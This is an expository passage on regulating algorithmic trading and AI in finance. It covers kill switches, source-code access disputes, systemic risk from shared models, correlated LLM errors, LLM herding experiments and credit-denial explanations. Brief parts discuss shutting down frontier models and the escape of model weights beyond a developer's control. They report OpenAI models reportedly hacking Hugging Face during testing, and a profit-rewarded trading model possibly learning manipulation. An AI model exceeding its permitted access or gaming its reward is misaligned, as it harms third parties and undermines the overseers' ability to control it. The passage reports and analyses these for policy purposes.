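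The standard's "kill functionality" is only the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders, on any or all exchanges. To use it selectively, the firm must know which program and which trader or client sent each order. Cancellation alone would not have saved Knight, because it cannot reverse completed trades and Power Peg would have kept sending new orders. The standard therefore also requires firms to be able to shut a program down without causing disorderly trading, and to plan how they will manage the positions left behind.

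In June 2018 the PRA, the British prudential supervisor, published its own expectations of firms that trade by algorithm (PRA, 2018). Its version of the kill switch stops trading altogether or blocks a user's access, and only a person can restart trading. Firms should have both manual and automatic switches and periodically test how fast they work. As in bank model validation, a program's developers should not be the ones who test it. Every variation of a program, even a regional one, counts as a new algorithm that needs its own tests and approval. Firms should not split a big change into small ones that receive easier tests. The PRA also expected risk managers to watch for trading partners with similar strategies.

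### The American dispute over source code

The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed similar rules but abandoned them. *Regulation Automated Trading* (Regulation AT, 2015) would have required trading firms, their brokers and the exchanges each to apply limits and other risk controls. According to the National Law Review's *CFTC Proposes Algorithmic Trading Regulations*, trading firms would also have needed a kill switch that could disengage the trading program, cancel its orders and prevent new ones.

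The most contentious part would have required firms to keep copies of their source code, with a history of changes, and open them to inspection under the CFTC's ordinary recordkeeping rules. Many firms regarded their code as their most valuable property and feared that hackers would steal it from the government. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, replied that regulators could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone.

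The CFTC offered a compromise in its revised *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016). Officials could see the code only with a subpoena or through a "special call", and the commissioners would have to approve either one. The special call was meant for cases such as a sudden market disruption, when officials needed to understand an event but were not investigating a violation. The revision also reduced the levels of control from three to two and, by the CFTC's estimate, would cover about 120 trading firms.

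In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, Giancarlo (2016) objected that a special call would take away the owner's chance to contest the demand. He pointed out that the CFTC could already obtain code by subpoena, and that a special call would be no faster because both required a vote of the commissioners. He also warned that other regulators would follow and might demand the code for Apple's iPhone or Tesla's driverless steering. His point about speed is hard to answer, but his argument was about the owner's rights, and he accepted that regulators sometimes needed to see the code.

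Other critics doubted that the CFTC could understand the code. Several said that officials could not tell from the code alone why a program had gone wrong, because a change in market data or in the program's settings might have been the cause. The CFTC responded by adding *log files*, chronological records of what a program did, to the material that firms would have to keep.

In 2020 the CFTC voted three to two to withdraw its proposed Regulation Automated Trading. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejected access to code without a subpoena, the registration of more trading firms and detailed lists of required controls. Heath Tarbert, the chairman, argued that such a list would have kept the controls of 2015 in place while technology changed. At the same time, the CFTC proposed three brief principles that would require exchanges to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions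 from electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders and report significant disruptions.

Rostin Behnam, who voted against the withdrawal, cited Knight and a 2019 episode in which the volume of data from trading in one interest rate future reportedly rose tenfold. He thought the new principles required nothing new of exchanges. Brian Quintenz, who voted for the withdrawal, largely agreed, writing that the proposal merely codified what exchanges already did, but the two disagreed about whether existing practice was good enough.

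### Controlling behavior without explaining it

These rules mostly concern what a program does. A price filter blocks an order at an absurd price whether it comes from a typing error, leftover code or a learned model. This approach suits failures that develop faster than people can diagnose them. Knight's engineers did not find the cause in time, but with clear instructions they could have disconnected the router anyway.

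The European rules require compliance staff to have at least a general idea of how the firm's algorithms work, and technical staff to know more. The firm's regular self-assessment should give it a "full understanding" of its systems. The PRA expects senior management to understand the firm's algorithmic trading, and expects the firm to document each program's strategy in terms its overseers can follow. But neither text bars a firm from launching a program whose individual orders no one can explain. A firm could probably meet these requirements with an opaque model if its staff knew the model's purpose, inputs, limits and likely failures.

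A *learned trading policy* is a model trained to turn market conditions into orders. One way to train it is to let it trade in a simulated market and adjust it towards whatever earns the most. Testers cannot check its strategy rule by rule, so they have to sample its behavior, and the sample may miss the conditions in which it acts strangely. Simulations based on past prices are also limited because those prices do not react to the model's own orders.

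Frequent retraining, already difficult for bank validators, is also hard to reconcile with the PRA's policy on variations. If each retrained version counts as a new algorithm, a firm that retrains nightly needs new tests and a new approval every day. If retrained versions don't count as new, many small changes can add up without any new test.

Access to the code would also help less with a learned model. The CFTC's 2016 definition of source code included the parameters used in trading, which would presumably cover the model's weights. But an official who read thousands of weights would learn little about what the model would do. Log files would be more useful, though they record only what has already happened.

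Hard limits on orders work as well on a learned policy as on any other program, but they are weaker against harm that stays within the limits. A model rewarded only for profit might learn to place and cancel modest orders in a way that misleads other traders, which can be illegal manipulation, without exceeding a cap. The EU standard separately requires automated surveillance for signs of manipulation. Like the limits, this surveillance is a check on behavior, but recognizing a pattern is harder than comparing an order with a number.

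### Kill switches in AI bills

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of frontier AI models to build an off switch. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. At first it would have applied mainly to models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the model and all derivatives under its control. It would also have had to describe in advance when it would do so.

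The bill has other parallels with the trading rules. Developers would have had to test a model before releasing it and take reasonable care that the model's actions could be traced back to it, much as an EU trading firm must know which program sent an order. A senior officer would have signed a yearly statement of compliance, as a broker's chief executive does under the SEC's market access rule. However, there is no evidence that the bill's drafters borrowed from the trading rules. Its requirements for developers cite no trading rule and refer instead to guidance from technical bodies such as the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

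On 23 July 2026 two members of the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Sweezy's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* (2026) reported that the bill came days after OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal testing. There is no evidence so far that the sponsors drew on trading rules, and the shared name proves little, because engineers used it for emergency stops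 on machinery long before either.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objected that lawmakers had not made clear who would activate an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Trading firms can answer these questions fairly precisely because they name the people responsible, trace each order to a program and set numerical limits, such as a maximum position. An AI developer can count how many requests a model handles, but has no comparable number for determining that the model has become dangerous.

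### Why a model is harder to withdraw

A trading firm's orders must pass through a few points to have any effect, which makes them easier to stop. The firm can block them at its own router, and its broker or the exchange can refuse them, without anyone having to find or delete the program that sent them.

A developer that runs a model only on its own servers has a similar control, since it can refuse all requests. But shutting down a widely used model could disrupt thousands of products whose owners have no replacement ready, whereas others can usually keep trading when one trading firm halts. A kill switch that works perfectly in a test still offers little protection if using it would be too disruptive. The California bill included a requirement that developers consider, before a shutdown, whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

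Once someone else has a copy of the weights, the developer can no longer control that copy. It can run on any suitable computers, and the developer may not know where they are. The bill therefore limited a full shutdown to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. It treated the theft or escape of weights as a safety incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and it would have required developers to report such incidents within 72 hours.

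The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's models, but only for customers using enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so someone with a stolen copy could have stayed below that threshold.

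## The Financial Stability Board's 2017 report on shared models and suppliers

Banks validate their own models, and trading firms cap their own orders. But when many firms use the same model or supplier, a single fault can hit all of them at once. No individual firm can see this danger, and every firm can pass its own checks while still being exposed to it.

Dangers of this kind belong to *systemic risk*, the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system as a whole stops working properly. A failed bank may be unable to repay other banks, which then get into difficulty themselves. Trouble also spreads through prices, because a firm that needs cash sells assets, the price falls, and other holders of those assets may have to sell too. And firms can get into trouble together without infecting one another, simply because they all made the same mistake. (The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk"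 for something else, large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models.)

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) applied this way of thinking to learned models in its report of 1 November 2017.

### Two workshops and little data

The FSB's Financial Innovation Network, chaired by John Schindler of the Federal Reserve, wrote the report. The drafters came from central banks and regulators in nine jurisdictions, the EU's securities regulator and the FSB's staff. They held workshops in San Francisco on 4 April 2017 and in Basel on 27 June. Seven financial institutions, six AI firms, three large technology companies and two industry organisations sent representatives. The drafters also spoke to firms privately and read academic and industry writing.

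Because there was so little data on adoption, the report described what could happen without estimating how likely it was. It did include some reassuring evidence from another FSB group, which had found no sign that robo-advisers, which give automated investment advice, were converging on the same algorithms or portfolios.

The FSB also thought that machine learning might make markets safer. If firms developed different trading programs, their trades might become less alike, and faster processing of information might correct mispriced assets before a bubble formed. But when a fund finds a successful strategy whose returns don't move with everyone else's, other funds can adopt it until the returns do move together.

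### From one firm to the whole system

The report's most distinctive idea is that if an important group of institutions used the same data and algorithms, a shock could affect the group "as if it were a single node" in a network. This could happen even if the group consisted of thousands of legally separate firms.

If fifty funds buy the same feed of card spending data and the supplier changes how it counts refunds, all fifty models could detect a fall in retail sales that never happened, and all fifty funds could sell the same shares. The falling share prices would then seem to confirm the false signal. Limits on each fund's trading don't prevent this, since every fund can stay within its own limit while they all sell. The FSB also considered a shock that doesn't involve an error, in which a rival works out the common strategy and trades against it.

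This idea drew partly on earlier work on financial networks. The FSB argued that connections between firms can absorb shocks up to a point but spread extreme ones, citing Andrew Haldane's 2009 speech *Rethinking the financial network*.

The second danger was dependence on a few suppliers. Financial firms often have the same reasons for choosing a supplier, including reputation, scale and compatible systems, so one or a few sellers could come to dominate the market. If a major supplier went bankrupt or its systems failed, many institutions could be disrupted at once. Some suppliers were also outside the reach of financial supervisors, or might not know the law that applied to their customers.

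The FSB's third concern was opacity. Bank validators worry that they can't see what is wrong with an opaque model, but the FSB was worried about effects beyond the firm's own balance sheet, especially in a crisis. If several firms trade with models they do not understand, neither they nor their supervisors can easily predict how the models' trades will interact in the market. The FSB also noted that firms may overlook this problem when an opaque model performs better than one they can interpret.

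In October 2023 a Bank of England staff blog warned about opaque trading models in nearly the same words as this passage. Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) quotes the blog's warning. Both the passage and the blog say that it would be difficult for firms and supervisors to "predict how actions directed by models will affect markets". Because the wording is copied, it counts as a documented borrowing under the test used here.

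Finally, developers were training many of the models in a period of low volatility. A model trained only on data from calm markets may recommend the wrong action in a crisis or a deep recession. The FSB saw the same weakness in stress tests, in which a bank estimates its losses under bad conditions. If the bank used a machine learning model trained on little data from actual crises, it might miss the risks the test was meant to find.

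Longer records would help, but perhaps not enough. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), economists at the London School of Economics and the Bank of Canada, argued that financial crises are hard to model with machine learning because they are infrequent and unique. A model trained on the 2008 crisis has data from only one crisis, and the next may start somewhere else.

The FSB's remedies were mild compared with these dangers. It wanted firms to test models properly, keep them auditable and hire people who could oversee them. It also wanted authorities to keep monitoring the use of models, and hoped for progress in interpreting them. It did not propose a limit on how many firms could use the same model, or a new power over suppliers.

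The report also has a one-page annex on AI ethics, which mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about AI systems that surpass human abilities. The FSB noted that such systems could bring new challenges and unintended consequences, then discussed bias in hiring, prison sentencing and credit. The annex shows that people drafting financial policy in 2017 knew of Bostrom's argument, but they drew no conclusion for supervisors from it and did not connect it with the dangers in the body of their report.

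### Ten lenders and one model

A supervisor who looks at firms one by one can miss the first of these dangers, as an invented example shows. Ten lenders each have a 5% chance that their credit model contains a serious error this year, and a lender with such an error fails. In the first case, each lender has its own model and the errors are independent. In the second, two suppliers each provide a model to five lenders. In the third, all ten lenders use one supplier's model.

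| | Ten independent models | Two independent suppliers | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that any lender fails | 40% | 9.75% | 5% |
| Chance that three or more fail | 1.2% | 9.75% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten fail | about 1 in 10 trillion | 0.25% | 5% |

If ten lenders each face a 5% chance that their model fails, the expected number of failures is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, whether they use independent models or share one. An examiner at any one lender would find the same 5% risk either way. But the chance that all ten fail rises from about 1 in 10 trillion (0.05^10) with independent models to 5% with a shared one.

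Sharing a model also reduces the number of years in which any lender fails. With ten separate models, at least one lender fails in about four years out of ten, compared with one year out of twenty when they share a model. A supervisor who judged the shared model by its record could easily conclude that it was safer.

Which arrangement is safer depends partly on how many lender failures the system can survive. If borrowers can go elsewhere when one or two lenders fail but not when three do, the shared model is about four times as dangerous as ten separate ones. Two suppliers are even more dangerous by that measure, because a failure at either one brings down five lenders. But if the catastrophe to avoid is losing all ten, two suppliers are much safer than one.

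Sharing a model can reduce ordinary losses but increase the risk of a collapse. A supplier with ten customers can afford more testing than a small lender can, which might cut the chance of a serious error from 5% to 1%. Expected failures among the ten lenders would then fall from 0.5 to 0.1. But the chance of all ten failing together would be 1%, vastly higher than if each used an independent model.

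But the first column understates the risk because it assumes independent errors. Ten lenders that built their own models in 2017 would all have used data from the same long economic expansion, and a recession could expose the same gap in each model. A second supplier reduces the risk only to the extent that its model makes different mistakes.

### Gensler and Bailey's deep learning paper

Three years after the FSB report, Gensler and Bailey (2020), in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, narrowed the question to deep learning, a form of machine learning that passes data through many layers of simple calculations. Gensler and Bailey, both then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that wide adoption of deep learning could make the financial system more uniform and interconnected and open gaps in regulation. They described five ways that wide adoption might make the system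 fragile.

These concerns overlap heavily with the FSB's, but Gensler and Bailey were more pessimistic about existing rules. They thought regulation built for earlier kinds of data analysis would probably fall short, and ended by considering policy tools to address systemic risk. Most bank supervisors at the time said the existing rules were largely sufficient.

Gary Gensler, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, brought its argument with him when he became chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. Vereckey's *This 2020 paper details SEC chair’s concerns about AI and finance* describes him as one of the first regulators to propose rules for AI. Those rules concerned conflicts of interest when firms use predictive analytics on their customers, and would not have stopped many firms from relying on the same model.

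### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In 2017 nobody knew how similar different suppliers' models would be. Large language models have since made this easier to measure, because researchers can ask hundreds of them the same questions.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other 349 models and 12,032 questions. Two good models will often agree just because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer.

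In the smaller collection, each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. They actually agreed 60% of the time. In the larger collection, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did models with the same underlying design. After accounting for these shared features, Kim and colleagues still found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This makes it harder for a bank to diversify by using the two best models on the market. One pair in the smaller collection, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two. A bank might buy both without realizing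 that they were, for practical purposes, the same model.

The comparison with chance probably exaggerates the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people taking the same test would also agree on their mistakes more than a third of the time. Giving the same wrong answer in a quiz is also very different from sharing a loss in a market.

In a more realistic test, the researchers had 20 language models rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions, then simulated a labour market where each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly selected language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor matches whom careful recruiters would also have rejected, so error doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, an applicant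 misjudged by one employer could not count on the next to judge them fairly. A borrower could face the same difficulty if lenders' models agreed this closely.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade other models' answers. The grading models overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. This weakens the comparisons between models that SR 11-7 recommends, because two models that make the same mistakes can both appear sound when compared with each other.

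### An experiment in which AI agents did not follow the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the Federal Reserve System, obtained a more encouraging result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They studied *herding*, in which traders disregard their own information and follow other traders. Herding can inflate bubbles and deepen crashes.

They repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded an imaginary asset, this time with language models as the traders. In the simpler version, the asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees the price and all earlier trades. The price rises after a purchase and falls after a sale. Before receiving the signal, traders state what they would do in either case, which shows whether the signal affects their decisions.

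Hansen and Lee averaged the results of four models: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. The models followed their private signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. The models traded in the same direction whatever the signal in 9% of cases, compared with 19% for the professionals, and those trades by the models went against the market. In a second version, where traders could not be sure whether anything had changed the asset's value, the models followed their signals 97% of the time and the professionals 51%.

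The models traded independently of the crowd partly because they failed to take earlier trades into account. In one round, most of the earlier trades had been purchases and the price was about 62. One model used only the signal's 70% accuracy to estimate the asset's value, and got 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. Using the earlier trades as well would have raised those estimates to 96 and 83, so the profitable choice was to follow the crowd and buy in both cases.

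In the second version, Hansen and Lee gave the models guidance on making the most profitable decisions. The share of decisions that followed the private signal fell from 97% to 19%, and 59% of the time the models traded in one direction regardless of the signal. Hansen and Lee saw this guidance as a stand-in for the fine-tuning that a financial firm would probably do before letting a model trade. If they are right, the second version, in which the models herded more, is the better guide to the models firms will use.

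Herding also differs from the FSB's single node, because a herding trader copies others, whereas firms with the same model and data act alike without looking at one another. In this experiment every trader had a separate private signal, so models that all followed the same rule could still make different trades. If they had shared one data feed, they would all have bought together. Three of the four models followed their signals in every decision of the second version. That is excellent behaviour for a trader with independent information, but it would be worrying in a market where everyone buys information from one vendor. Hansen and Lee mention the danger of many firms using similar models but deliberately leave it aside.

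In one of the economists' smaller tests, the models followed the signal 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad. When the economists swapped the colours, this fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models sold on good news and bought on bad. They had evidently learned the usual meaning of red and green from human writing. Habits learned from similar text could lead models to make similar mistakes, even at firms that have never used the same supplier.

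Later experiments have not settled the matter. *Machine Spirits* (2026) describes a market with six traders and fifty rounds in which different language models behaved very differently. It suggests that earlier studies may have found calm AI markets because they included so few kinds of model. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that AI traders showed pronounced human-like biases and acted on their expectations more consistently than people do. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress, the condition that most concerned the FSB.

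### Supervision reaches the suppliers

Of the FSB's concerns, the one about suppliers has the clearest parallel in law. According to HM Treasury (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had monitored the risk from outside suppliers since 2017, and from cloud companies in particular since 2018. In 2021 the committee concluded that growing reliance on a few of them could threaten financial stability unless regulators had more direct oversight. The UK Parliament passed a law to allow this oversight in 2023.

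The Treasury decides which suppliers count as "critical third parties". It named the first four in July 2026: the relevant subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), these companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The regulators can collect information from the companies and enforce rules written for them. Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

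The European Union did this a few months earlier, under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and the three EU financial authorities used the registers to identify suppliers that much of the industry depends on. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) lists the factors they considered, including a supplier's importance to the whole system, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. Suppliers could contest the assessment before the final decision. In November 2025 the authorities named 19 companies. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), these include cloud, data centre and network providers and sellers of specialised financial technology.

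Both laws give supervisors the direct view of suppliers that the FSB had found missing in 2017. But there is no evidence that either law came from the FSB's report on AI. The Treasury traces the British regime to the Financial Policy Committee's own work, and the worry about cloud computing would have existed without machine learning.

The laws also address only part of the problem, because they are meant to keep services running and to restore them quickly after a failure. In the invented example, the shared model could run without interruption and still ruin all ten lenders because its forecasts were wrong. The British regulators oversee the resilience of services that suppliers provide to financial firms. The first four suppliers they designated did not include a company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

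A bank that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers depends less on the supplier, since it can keep using its copy if the supplier goes out of business. But fifty banks that download the same model still share its errors.

### Monitoring eight years later

The FSB returned to AI in 2024 and surveyed its members for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It received 28 responses, one from an international organisation and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Most authorities now collected data on AI use, but fewer than half did so every year and none did so more often.

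Regulators' best information was about suppliers. The FSB drew on British surveys which found that outside companies had implemented 33% of financial firms' AI applications in 2024, up from 17% two years earlier. The three most frequently named model suppliers accounted for 44% of all mentions, up from 18%. Dependence on outside companies was growing quickly, but firms rated only about 16% of the applications those companies implemented as highly material to their business.

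They knew far less about whether AI was making firms act alike. Few authorities collected any information on this, and the FSB cited its own 2017 report on how hard such monitoring would be. It found "little empirical evidence" that AI-driven correlations had affected markets so far. It mentioned a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that trading volumes and price movements were associated with ChatGPT outages. This suggests that a noticeable number of investors were using the same service, but not that it led them to make the same trades.

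The FSB proposed that authorities count how many institutions use each of the most popular models and data sources. A supervisor could at least use these counts to see which column of the ten-lender table applied. The counts would miss similarities between models from different companies, which Kim and colleagues found to be considerable. The FSB admitted that direct measures, such as tests of how AI models interact under stress, did not yet exist. It consulted on AI again in 2026.

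The FSB's treatment of AI that pursues the wrong goals changed more. In 2017 it covered the subject only in the ethics annex, if at all, but in 2024 it listed "misaligned" AI among the vulnerabilities of the financial system. Jonathan Hall, a Bank of England policymaker, had linked this danger to the older concern about shared behaviour. According to Financial Institutions News' *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*, he feared that trading programs based on deep learning could make markets brittle and highly correlated, and that the programs' incentives could diverge from the public good.

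The FSB uses the term "misaligned" broadly, for any AI whose goals, outputs or decisions depart from the standards its developers or users intended, and it counts false statements by language models as a possible cause. In 2025 it could not name a specific way to measure the danger. It suggested that authorities look at the share of critical AI systems that are not calibrated to stay within legal, regulatory and ethical bounds, but a supervisor would first have to know which systems were misaligned to calculate that share.

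## Explaining a refusal of credit

The Financial Stability Board worried about opaque models because neither firms nor supervisors could predict how trading with them would affect markets. US lenders had a more immediate problem because they must tell applicants why they refuse them credit. Using a model that nobody can explain may therefore be unlawful, even if its forecasts are excellent. SR 11-7 left banks some room to use opaque models cautiously, as Brainard pointed out in 2018. But SR 11-7 is only guidance, whereas the duty to give reasons comes from an act of Congress.

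### What the lender must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires an *adverse action notice* when a lender refuses an application, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. The lender must give the applicant a statement of specific reasons, or explain how to get one. Regulation B, which implements the act, adds more detailed rules. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) brings many of them together.

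A lender's reasons for refusing credit must accurately describe the factors it actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of internal standards or failed to reach a passing score. If a scoring system marks an applicant down for the age of their car, the lender must disclose this, even if the applicant can't see what an old car has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against them. Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB's official interpretation advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

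Congress had two main purposes when it added this requirement in 1976. A lender that must explain its decisions is less likely to discriminate, and an applicant who knows the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake. An opaque model threatens both purposes. If the lender doesn't know that the model relied on a wrong figure for the applicant's debts, the applicant has little chance of finding out.

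The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers anyone who takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report, including landlords, employers and insurers. If a lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. The limit is four factors, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. The lender must also identify the credit bureau that supplied the score, so the applicant knows where to dispute an error.

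The two laws can require different reasons for the same refusal, because the FCRA factors explain the credit score while the ECOA reasons explain the lender's decision. Suppose a lender's model combines a credit score with other information. High card balances lowered an applicant's score, but the model rejected the applicant mainly because of a job change last month. The lender must disclose the card balances under FCRA and the job change under ECOA. If it disclosed only the factors behind the score, it would violate ECOA.

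### How the CFPB's position changed

In July 2020 the CFPB was fairly relaxed about machine learning. In its blog post *Innovation spotlight*, it expressed hope that AI could help lenders assess people whom traditional methods could not score. The bureau had estimated in 2015 that 26 million American adults had no credit record and another 19 million had too little information for a widely used scoring model. In 2020 it also worried that legal uncertainty was discouraging lenders from using AI.

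The CFPB reassured lenders that the rules had "built-in flexibility". A lender could list a factor without explaining how it related to creditworthiness, or give reasons that were not on the bureau's sample forms. The bureau thought this flexibility might suit models whose key variables were known but whose patterns were not intuitive.

Lenders could not be sure how the official examples of selecting the principal reasons for refusing credit, which dated from 1982, applied to modern models. The bureau still wanted to learn how accurate explanation tools were for complex models, and how lenders could describe unusual data and interactions among variables in words consumers would understand.

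Interactions between variables are awkward to explain because lenders must by law state the factors behind a refusal. In FinRegLab's decision tree, having four credit cards counts against an applicant only when the loan is large, so neither the number of cards nor the size of the loan is the reason on its own.

In May 2022, under a new director, the CFPB took a much stricter position. Its circular concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. The bureau also added a notice to the 2020 post that the post's description of the law was incomplete.

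The circular's most demanding part is a footnote about post hoc explanation tools. The CFPB wrote that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of these tools' approximations, and that this might not be possible for less interpretable models. A tool will produce a list of reasons for any refusal, so a plausible list is not evidence that the reasons are correct.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that ticked the nearest reason on a sample form. If a model rejected someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted low earnings. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped could not just write "purchasing history" and would probably have to disclose details such as the type of shop or the goods.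 As early as 2008, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit restricted credit lines partly because customers shopped at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

In this circular, the CFPB relied on the same provisions it had presented as flexible in 2020. Lenders had been free to depart from the sample form, and the bureau now emphasised that they had to whenever the form did not list the real reason. It also argued that lenders should take more care to name a factor precisely because they need not explain why it matters. An applicant who reads "income" when the model used their profession will draw the wrong conclusion.

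On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars, which appear on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day while reviewing all its guidance. The withdrawals were not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

Withdrawing the circulars did not change lenders' duties, because the circulars were statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) argued that companies still had to follow the law or risk private lawsuits, and that consumer lawyers could still cite the old guidance for its reasoning. But the CFPB no longer has guidance in force stating that a model's opacity is no defence, or that lenders must validate post hoc explanations. A lender could now argue for a looser reading of the law,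 but that reading would still have to fit the requirement to describe accurately the factors the lender considered.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, the best known of which removes liability for unequal outcomes between groups. None of them concerns the notice a lender must give when it refuses credit, so ECOA, FCRA and the notice provisions of Regulation B still apply to lenders that use machine learning.

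Some states and campaigners want banks to disclose more. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and to let them correct errors, according to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. This would help an applicant whose file contains a mistake, but a long list of data doesn't by itself show which items affected the decision.

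In November 2026 the campaign group Better Markets criticised the OCC's new AI framework for national banks, saying it did not address models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group also wanted independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. ECOA already requires lenders to give reasons for these decisions, so the audits would be the larger change, since applicants currently have no practical way to check those reasons.

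### How a lender computes the reasons

The official interpretation of Regulation B describes two methods for identifying the reasons for a refusal, both designed for scorecards. In each, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average, then lists the factors where the applicant fell furthest short. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The lender can also use another method that gives substantially similar results.

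This works because the points on a scorecard add up. A model made of hundreds of decision trees has no separate points for income or card use, and the effect of each may depend on the other. Many lenders' tools therefore use *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint gain fairly among the members of a group. SHAP, the method Upstart used, applies them to the variables in a model.

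The calculation needs a reference applicant for comparison. The tool starts with the model's forecast for this person, replaces their facts with the real applicant's one at a time, and records how much the forecast changes at each step. The size of a step can depend on which facts the tool has already replaced. The tool therefore averages over every possible order:

Shapley value of a factor = average, over all orders, of (forecast just after adding the factor − forecast just before)

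In a hypothetical case, a lender's model uses only two inputs: income and card use (the share of their card limits that a person has borrowed). The model forecasts a 22% chance of default for an applicant, and the lender refuses the loan. The table gives the forecasts the tool needs for two reference applicants.

| Facts taken from the real applicant | Default risk, first reference | Default risk, second reference |
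|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 16% |
| Income only | 14% | 21% |
| Card use only | 20% | 17% |
| Both | 22% | 22% |

With the first reference, adding the applicant's income first raises the risk by 4 points, from 10% to 14%, and adding it after card use raises the risk by 2 points, from 20% to 22%. Income therefore gets the average, 3 points. Card use adds 10 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so it gets 9. The two values sum to 12, the gap between 10% and 22%. The lender would name card use as the main reason for the refusal.

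With the second reference, income adds 5 percentage points and card use adds 1, in either order. These sum to 6, the gap between 16% and 22%. The lender would now name income as the main reason, even though the applicant, the model and the forecast are the same.

Both calculations are correct. The first reference applicant might be a typical accepted borrower, with an income only somewhat higher than the refused applicant's but far less card borrowing. The second might be someone who barely qualified, with a much higher income but nearly the same card use. The refused applicant therefore differs from the first mostly in card use and from the second mostly in income.

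The choice of reference was already a problem before machine learning. The two methods in the official interpretation use different comparison groups, so even a simple scorecard could produce different main reasons under each. Lenders can therefore follow the regulation and still disagree about the main reason. A lender could also choose the reference that produces the least embarrassing reasons. To detect this, an examiner would need to know which reference the lender used, and the applicant's notice does not reveal it.

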